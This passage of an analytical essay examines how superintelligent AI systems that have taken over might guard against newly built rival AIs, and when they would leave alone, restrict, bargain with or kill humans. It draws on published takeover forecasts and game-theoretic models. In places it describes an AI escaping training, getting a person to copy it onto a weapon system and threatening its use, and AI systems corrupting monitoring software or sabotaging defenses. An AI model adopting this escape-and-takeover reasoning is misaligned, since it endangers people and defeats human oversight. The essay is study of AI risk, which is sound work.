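Defense could also take far more resources than Christiano estimated. If incumbents put an extra 1% of their resources into stronger buildings, spare factories and safer software, that would be ten billion times his estimate of a trillionth. His estimate is thus more plausible for watching and restraining people than for making infrastructure robust to any superintelligence that humans might build next, as Soares described.

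But incumbents might need much of this protection even if humans posed no threat. They have to guard against accidents, their own faulty systems and perhaps one another. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about weapons that could destroy the whole world: any civilization that wants to survive has to deal with them, whether or not it wants to keep one institution in power forever. If the incumbents have already hardened everything for other reasons, protection against a newcomer may take almost no additional resources. The commenter who proposed AI police seems to have assumed this, since the police were to be copies of already "impregnable" machines.

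The better hardening works, the less the incumbents need prevention. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that a preemptive strike is necessary only against an attack with no realistic defense. If defense is at least as easy as attack, building defenses makes at least as much sense as striking first. The essay's example is tiny machines that spread like bacteria. If defensive machines could reliably stop them, there would be no need to strike first, but a hostile superintelligence would then choose a different weapon.

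A defender's average strength is therefore of little use if one field is still open to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which considers whether obedient AI systems could protect humans from hostile ones, calls this the "single domain theorem". An attacker that can win in one field defeats the whole defense if that field is enough for a takeover. The essay presents layers of imperfect protection as the most promising approach, but it rates biology as strongly favoring attackers and the overall balance as uncertain. The theorem is almost true by definition. It also concerns takeover, and more fields might be sufficient for a newcomer that only wanted to do serious damage.

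### Interception: stopping an attack that has begun

If a newcomer exists and some weakness is still open, the incumbents have to recognize the attack and stop it before the damage is permanent. Suppose each step of the attack has an independent 30% chance of alerting them. The chance of going unnoticed is then about two in 100 million for a plan with 50 steps, 3% for one with ten, and 34% for one with three. Interception therefore works well against large projects, such as building an army, but poorly against a short attack that an efficient newcomer has prepared in private.

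A plan with only a few steps can be very destructive. In a hypothetical example from *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an AI escapes from training, persuades a person to copy it to a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again. Defenders have to interrupt one of these few steps. AI incumbents could probably make firing the weapon much harder by never connecting it to anything a person could reach.

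Speed matters most for damage that spreads by itself. If a hostile program started on one machine and doubled its reach every minute, it would be on about 1,000 machines after 10 minutes and a million after 20. Incumbents that think very fast could use those minutes to respond, but thinking fast would not help against damage that was already complete when they noticed it.

The incumbents would also have to deal with false alarms. If one person in a million looked suspicious on a given day, eight billion people would cause 8,000 alarms a day. A civilization with billions of watchers could easily investigate them all. The danger is in responding automatically, before investigating. If the incumbents shut down part of their network whenever they saw a certain pattern, a newcomer could do some damage just by imitating the pattern.

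Better detection may also make a newcomer attack sooner. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its owners to shut it down could reasonably prefer an attack with a small chance of success to certain defeat. An AI might also attack because it had misjudged its chances. Incumbents should therefore expect some attacks that are likely to fail. Each would give them reason to look for others, and a newcomer that attacked early would have had less time to find a serious flaw.

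Combining the three defenses should work much better than any one alone. Suppose, for illustration, that prevention misses 10% of newcomers, hardening leaves a usable flaw for 1% of those, and interception stops half of the resulting attacks. If the defenses fail independently, one newcomer in 2,000 succeeds. But a newcomer able to corrupt the software that tracks chips, searches for flaws and raises alarms would get past all three at once.

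### Why obedient AI might fail to protect the world

Byrnes (2022) considered a similar problem in a world that humans still run. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he argued that even powerful, well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would often fail to stop destructive ones. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and those AGIs may lack resources. The only adequate defense may be to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all. Byrnes did not expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

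Some of these reasons, including most of the legal ones, do not apply to AI incumbents. An obedient AI has to respect the law because its owners are liable for what it does. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares the forms such a defender could take. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. A police force has to wait until someone breaks a law, and has no authority abroad. An army can act abroad but may start a war. Meanwhile, a hostile AI can copy itself to any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money. But the law gives the defender some advantages, such as legitimate funds, public credibility and help from the authorities.

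| Reason why defense may fail | AI that obeys humans | AI incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is cheaper than defense | Applies | Applies in the same fields |
| Humans do not trust the defender to act | Applies | Does not apply |
| The law forbids early or foreign action | Applies | Applies only if incumbents bind themselves or one another |
| The defender has too few resources | Often applies | Rarely applies, except perhaps early on |
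| Defense requires preventing every dangerous AI | Applies | Applies, but incumbents can do much more about it |

Much of Byrnes's case does not apply when the defenders are superintelligent incumbents. He thought the only workable solutions might be to prevent all AGIs by force, to defend the world with friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct or shut down, or to build an enormous defense system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He considered all three unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGIs so aggressively. Incumbents would already be beyond human correction, and they could use force or build the defense system without anyone's permission.

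Incumbents that cared about human freedom or property would still be at some disadvantage, because they might refuse to search homes without good reason or to punish people who had not yet done anything. A newcomer could then develop more easily, though people would also have less reason to build one.

### Several incumbents and one newcomer

One reader of Soares's essay noticed that it seemed to assume a single AI in charge of the world, and thought this unlikely. If there are several incumbents, any one that guards against newcomers also protects the others, so each may wait for another to do it.

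Suppose that newcomers threaten an expected loss of 10% of everything the incumbents own, and that complete protection would take 2%. A single incumbent would give up the 2%. If there were ten equal incumbents, each would expect to lose only 1% of the total, so none would provide the protection alone. They would all gain by contributing 0.2% each, but only if they could agree to do so and make sure that nobody cheated. This problem disappears if protection takes as little as Christiano thought, a trillionth of the total, because even one of a billion equal incumbents would gain more from complete protection than it gave up.

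Money is only part of the difficulty, because builders can choose where to work. Suppose there is one newcomer in each of ten incumbents' territories. Nine of the incumbents each have a 0.1% chance of missing theirs, and the tenth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one newcomer gets through is then about 21%. Even if the nine made no mistakes, it would still be 20%. They would reduce the risk more by helping the tenth incumbent, or taking over its monitoring, than by improving their own.

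Hardening causes less trouble of this kind because an incumbent that strengthens its own data centers gets most of the benefit. Interception by a single capable incumbent might be enough to protect everyone, but the others would have to let it act on their territory. They might refuse, because machines that can find a hidden newcomer can also find an incumbent's military secrets. The newcomer could then hide best in places that one incumbent won't let another search.

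An incumbent might also help a newcomer on purpose. European powers in North America armed Native American nations against rival European colonies, and some of those nations preserved their independence for decades by playing France against Britain. Their position weakened greatly after France gave up its mainland territory in 1763. More recently, France helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona, and China gave Pakistan, India's rival, substantial help with its nuclear weapons.

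An incumbent that sponsored a newcomer's attack on a rival would risk being damaged too. Suppose two incumbents each own half the world's resources. The attack would let the sponsor seize 5% of the total from its weakened rival, but the sponsor would lose its whole 50% if the damage spread. Helping the newcomer is then worthwhile only if the chance of spread is below about 9%. A sponsor would therefore prefer to supply weapons whose damage stays contained and to keep control of the newcomer, which might leave the human builders with little say in how the newcomer was used.

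All the incumbents nevertheless have an interest in stopping outsiders they don't control. One commenter on Soares's essay expected that several AIs could simply agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out. Another replied that game theory makes coordination hard, and that it was unclear why AIs should find it easier to coordinate with one another than with humans. A third pointed out that colonial powers, and even members of the same expedition, fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples. The incumbents therefore don't need lasting peace among themselves to defeat humans, but a newcomer that needs only one successful attack could still benefit from their quarrels.

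Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because outsiders who had them could do great harm without catching up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Their cooperation probably prevented a good deal of proliferation, although it did not stop North Korea. Many countries also had their own reasons not to build the weapons.

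Incumbents could try a similar agreement about AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful scenario in which the humans who control the first AGI declare a worldwide moratorium on developing and spreading others, share the benefits widely to win support, and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. If AI incumbents made the same bargain with one another, a fair share of the benefits would make them less tempted to sponsor a newcomer, and superintelligent inspectors should be harder to fool than human ones. But an incumbent that was losing a war might still arm a newcomer.

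## How would incumbents treat the humans who could build a newcomer?

Incumbents can act against the people who might build a newcomer before one appears, and they have roughly four choices.

| Response | What it costs the incumbents | What it leaves humans |
|---|---|---|
| Leave humans alone | The risk that a newcomer attacks | Their freedom, including the freedom to build one |
| Restrict their computing power | Monitoring and enforcement, and the risk of provoking an attack | Their lives and perhaps most of their comforts, but no powerful AI of their own |
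| Bargain with them | Whatever the incumbents pay, and the risk that humans cheat | A share of the incumbents' wealth for as long as the deal lasts |
| Kill them | Whatever humans are worth to the incumbents, and the risk of retaliation | Nothing |

Under a mild restriction, humans would lose their large data centers but could still use AI systems that the incumbents supplied. The restriction might become stricter, because it would have to cover ever smaller sites as better training methods reduced the number of chips a newcomer needed. The incumbents might end up inspecting people's homes.

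### When is restriction worth the risk?

Let p be the chance of a successful attack if the incumbents leave humans alone, and d the share of what the incumbents value that the attack would destroy. Restriction costs them a share c and prevents any new weapon. But with probability q it sets off an attack, perhaps because some group already has a hidden weapon and would rather use it than lose it. The incumbents do better by restricting humans if

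p × d > c + q × d.

Suppose d is 0.1, p is 0.001 and c is one in a million. If the incumbents leave humans alone, they lose 100 millionths of what they value, on average. If q is 0.00001, they would lose only 2 millionths by restricting humans, so they restrict them. If q is 0.01, they would lose 1,001 millionths by restricting humans, so they leave them alone.

The break-even value of q is just under 0.001, almost the same as p. Being dangerous therefore protects humans only if restricting them makes an attack at least about as likely as leaving them alone would. Builders who would attack regardless of how the incumbents behaved give the incumbents no reason for restraint. When q is below p, a more destructive weapon leaves humans worse off, because the incumbents gain more by restricting them.

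Humans are also safe from restriction if they are nearly harmless. With these numbers, restricting them isn't worthwhile if p is below one in 100,000, even if restriction never provokes anyone. Humans are worst off in between, when they pose enough of a threat to be noticed but not enough to deter restriction. A project to build a newcomer would probably have to pass through that range, because the incumbents could foresee the danger before the builders had anything to retaliate with. States have bombed unfinished nuclear reactors for the same reason.

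The same model can include the option of killing the humans. Let w be the value the incumbents would lose if humans were gone, and r the chance that an attempt to kill them sets off the attack. The next table gives each option's average loss in millionths, with p, d and c as before.

| Humans' position | Leave alone | Restrict | Kill | Incumbents' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot retaliate (q and r are 0) | 100 | 1 | w | Restrict, or kill if w is below 1 |
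| Weak threat (q and r are 0.00001) | 100 | 2 | 1 + w | Restrict, or kill if w is below 1 |
| Can punish restriction but not a surprise attack (q is 0.01, r is 0.0001) | 100 | 1,001 | 10 + w | Leave alone, or kill if w is below 90 |
| Can punish both (q and r are 0.01) | 100 | 1,001 | 1,000 + w | Leave alone |

The third row, where humans can retaliate against a ban on chips but not against a massacre, is the most worrying. Humans could be in this position because a ban takes time and gives them warning, while a sudden massacre might not. Their threat to retaliate would rule out the incumbents' mildest remedy, leaving the incumbents to either tolerate the danger or kill everyone. Incumbents that valued humanity at 50 millionths of everything would kill humans who had this deterrent, but would spare them if they had none.

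The model treats humans as one party, but a few people might build the newcomer while billions bore the consequences. People with no interest in building one couldn't easily prove that. The incumbents would act on their own estimate of p, which could be wrong.

### How many people would die?

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he expected about half of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die. He put the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%.

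| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry makes Earth uninhabitable or uses it up | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI systems actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Killing helps AI systems to take power or keep it | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if the first cause hasn't led to extinction |

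A newcomer would affect only the last row. Greenblatt pointed out that AI systems might not have total dominance after a takeover and might still be slightly threatened by humans, and that exterminating most people could then improve the AI systems' odds of keeping power. But killing fewer people might help AI systems that still needed human allies for a while.

Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because someone else would reward them for it. A small motive would usually stop them from killing people as a by-product of industry, since sparing humans would take so few of their resources, but it probably wouldn't stop them from killing people to gain or keep power. A large motive might, and Greenblatt gave about a 30% chance that they would be willing to spend more than a thousandth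 of all resources on keeping humans alive.

The model above shows why the strength of the incumbents' motive to spare humans matters. Greenblatt estimated that sparing harmless humans would take well under a billionth of the AI systems' resources. If humans can build a newcomer, the incumbents also have to restrict them, which takes a millionth in the example, at least a thousand times as much. An AI willing to give up at most a ten-millionth of those resources to keep humanity alive would spare harmless humans and kill dangerous ones. This result depends heavily on c. If restraining humans took less than a trillionth, as Christiano guessed, the risk of a newcomer would hardly increase the resources needed to keep humans alive.

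Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and very speculative, and one reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. John Clark Levin objected to the shape of the forecast because he thought either very few people or nearly everyone would die. His own figures, which include futures without a takeover, were a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If a takeover happened, he expected about 89% of people to die.

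Levin argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the resistance. He also argued that defenses tend to fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals that had been keeping deaths low. His argument is most convincing for AI systems that humans can still hurt. Incumbents that could disarm everyone without a fight would have less need to kill anyone, so they could restrict humans with few deaths. A credible human threat might make extermination more likely.

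### Could the two sides make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this reasoning to conflict between humans and AI. Suppose the incumbents have a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of everything. By fighting, they can expect to get about 89.9% of the total, and humans can expect 0.09%. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives humans between 0.09% and 10.1%. If the war would destroy only a ten-thousandth of everything, that range shrinks to between 0.10% and 0.11%. Nearly all of humans' room to bargain therefore comes from the damage they could do rather than their chance of winning.

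Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AI systems might fight anyway, and a newcomer makes each of them worse.

Incumbents and humans may disagree about who would win a war. AI abilities are hard to measure, there is no record of wars between humans and AI, and each side has reason to bluff. A newcomer's builders might not know what their system could do, and they could lose the weapon by demonstrating it.

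The balance of power may also shift. Goldstein worries that humans can't trust AI systems to keep honoring a bargain, because the systems will keep growing stronger. The incumbents have a similar worry about humans who could build a newcomer. Goldstein cites research suggesting that the motive for preventive war is much weaker if the rising side is unlikely to overtake the leader. But a newcomer could become dangerous without overtaking the incumbents, which makes this finding less reassuring. He adds that sudden gains are more dangerous than gradual ones, and that some bargains are unstable because they change the balance themselves. A bargain over computing power would do this, since every chip the incumbents let humans keep makes the next newcomer easier to build, and every chip humans give up makes it easier for the incumbents to break the deal.

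The third problem is a shortage of obvious limits on the fighting. Human enemies can often spare each other's civilians or cities, because each has its own to protect. AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centers may stand inside human cities. Even if both sides wanted a limited war, they might not find a limit that meant the same thing to both.

Goldstein restricts the argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. Much stronger systems would have no more reason to bargain with humans than people have to bargain with the ants they step on. A newcomer could restore some reason to bargain by making conflict dangerous for the incumbents again. But it would also restore the usual causes of war, so it is not clear that humans would be better off than if they posed no threat.

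His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on their growth, and more trade. If incumbents proposed inspections and a limit on human-built AI, this would be close to restriction, except that humans would get resources in return. The amount could not exceed what the incumbents would otherwise lose, which is 2 millionths in the example with a weak threat and 100 millionths when humans can punish both restriction and killing. Even the smaller amount might be generous by human standards, since two millionths of the sun's output is nearly 40 million times the energy humanity uses now.

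Humans might never receive what the incumbents promised them. In the discussion under Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argued that ordinary humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they can't verify or enforce it, and the superintelligence would sabotage any tools they requested for doing so. Tom Davidson replied to a similar worry that humans have working legal institutions, which make their promises more credible than those of AI systems plotting a coup. That helps before a takeover, while the law still has force. Once incumbents hold most of the world's weapons, humans would need some way to punish a breach, and they would lose it if the deal required them to disarm completely.

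### Do trade and property protect people?

Strong rulers often find it more profitable to tax people than to ruin them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and can take whatever humans make. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything in the first year, s the smaller amount it can seize in each later year, and T what it gets each year from a tax that leaves people willing to work. Let δ be the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. It prefers the tax if

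δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. In his account, the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't flee to a rival AI, and that the AI is impatient.

Thompson's model doesn't include the possibility that humans build rivals. Educated people with good tools produce more for the AI to tax, but they are also better able to build a newcomer. Suppose this danger reduces the AI's payoff by 1 unit a year while it taxes them, and by nothing once it has ruined them. Taxing them is then worth only 3 units a year, and δ must be at least 0.78 for the AI to prefer it to ruining them. If the danger takes away 3 units a year, taxing them is never better than ruining them, however patient the AI is. The AI could avoid this choice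 by banning human-built AI and taxing everything else, so Thompson's result still holds if the ban reduces the AI's payoff only slightly.

It also requires humans to produce something the incumbents want. Thompson argues that even an AI that is better at everything might leave simple work to people to save its own capacity for harder problems. If an AI needs nothing from humans, he suggests that they might offer it something in exchange for limiting the harm it causes. The right to build a newcomer may be one of the few things they could give up.

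Property rules might protect even people who produce nothing. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that Alaska's wealth is about $1 trillion and that the other 49 states could easily take it. He argues that they refrain mainly because a seizure would make everyone else fear being next and give them less reason to work or invest. If AI systems also owned property, seizing all human property would alarm the weaker AI systems in the same way.

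Daniel Filan objected in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AI systems could deny property rights only to those who no longer do useful work. Assadi replied that today's useful AI will probably be obsolete one day and will want to keep its savings. He added that weak groups can inflict losses on those who try to dispossess them, as insurgents do. Filan noted that humans could destroy more as AI systems' possessions become more valuable, unless security also improves.

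Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI dominates, because nobody else would be left to be alarmed, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. He thinks both are unlikely. But in the case considered here, the incumbents already hold nearly everything. If they are one system or act as one, property rules give humans little protection.

With several incumbents of unequal strength, the argument is still a reason not to kill people or take all they own, but it is a much weaker reason not to restrict them. The United States doesn't seize Alaskans' wealth, but it bars them from building nuclear weapons, and that ban doesn't make other Americans fear losing their houses. Similarly, a narrow ban on human-built AI wouldn't necessarily frighten the weaker incumbents. Killing everyone who might someday build something dangerous probably would, since the weaker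 incumbents could build dangerous things too.

### Armor instead of weapons

Humans could also try to become harder to kill without becoming more dangerous. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario in which a dominant AI releases a dozen engineered diseases in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such a clean victory is unlikely. He suggests that cleaner air could cut a disease's spread by a factor of four, immediate warning of infection by a factor of three, and modestly stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he considers enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. An engineered disease might spread more easily than those.

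He also expects software to favor defenders eventually, because developers with good AI tools will find the flaws in important programs before releasing them. He advises people to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and use it to attack. Even imperfect armor might deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose, if it made an attack very likely to fail at least in part.

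This kind of deterrence avoids the worst feature of the restriction model because it gives the incumbents no new reason to restrict anyone. An air filter, for example, makes killing people harder but can't damage a data center.

Buterin names three preconditions: local authorities that the dominant AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. The first condition fails if incumbents already hold most of the world's force. Humans would therefore have to put most of this protection in place before the incumbents took over, or persuade the incumbents to allow it.

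Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that such measures might prevent a sudden, total victory but denied that they would stop the AI from winning the war. France could have a power grid that no superintelligence could hack and still lose to an army of robots from American and Chinese factories. Another participant added that AI systems would be developing the defensive technologies and could do a poor job on any that would hinder them.

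These replies are strong against the hope that humans could win, but humans could deter incumbents without being able to win. In the restriction model, incumbents that were certain to win a war would still avoid it if they would lose more by fighting than the 100 millionths they stood to lose by leaving humans alone, or the 1 or 2 millionths they would lose by restricting them. Armor could raise the losses from killing humans above either amount. It would not protect people from incumbents that had much more to gain by removing them, for instance because they wanted the land.

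Better defenses would also protect the incumbents. Flawless software would keep a newcomer out of their data centers, just as it would keep attackers out of a hospital's computers. Protection against disease would stop a newcomer from using the threat of an epidemic to pressure incumbents that care about people. If these defenses brought the chance of a successful attack below one in 100,000, the incumbents in the example would have no reason to restrict humans to prevent newcomers, and people might be free to build whatever AI they liked.
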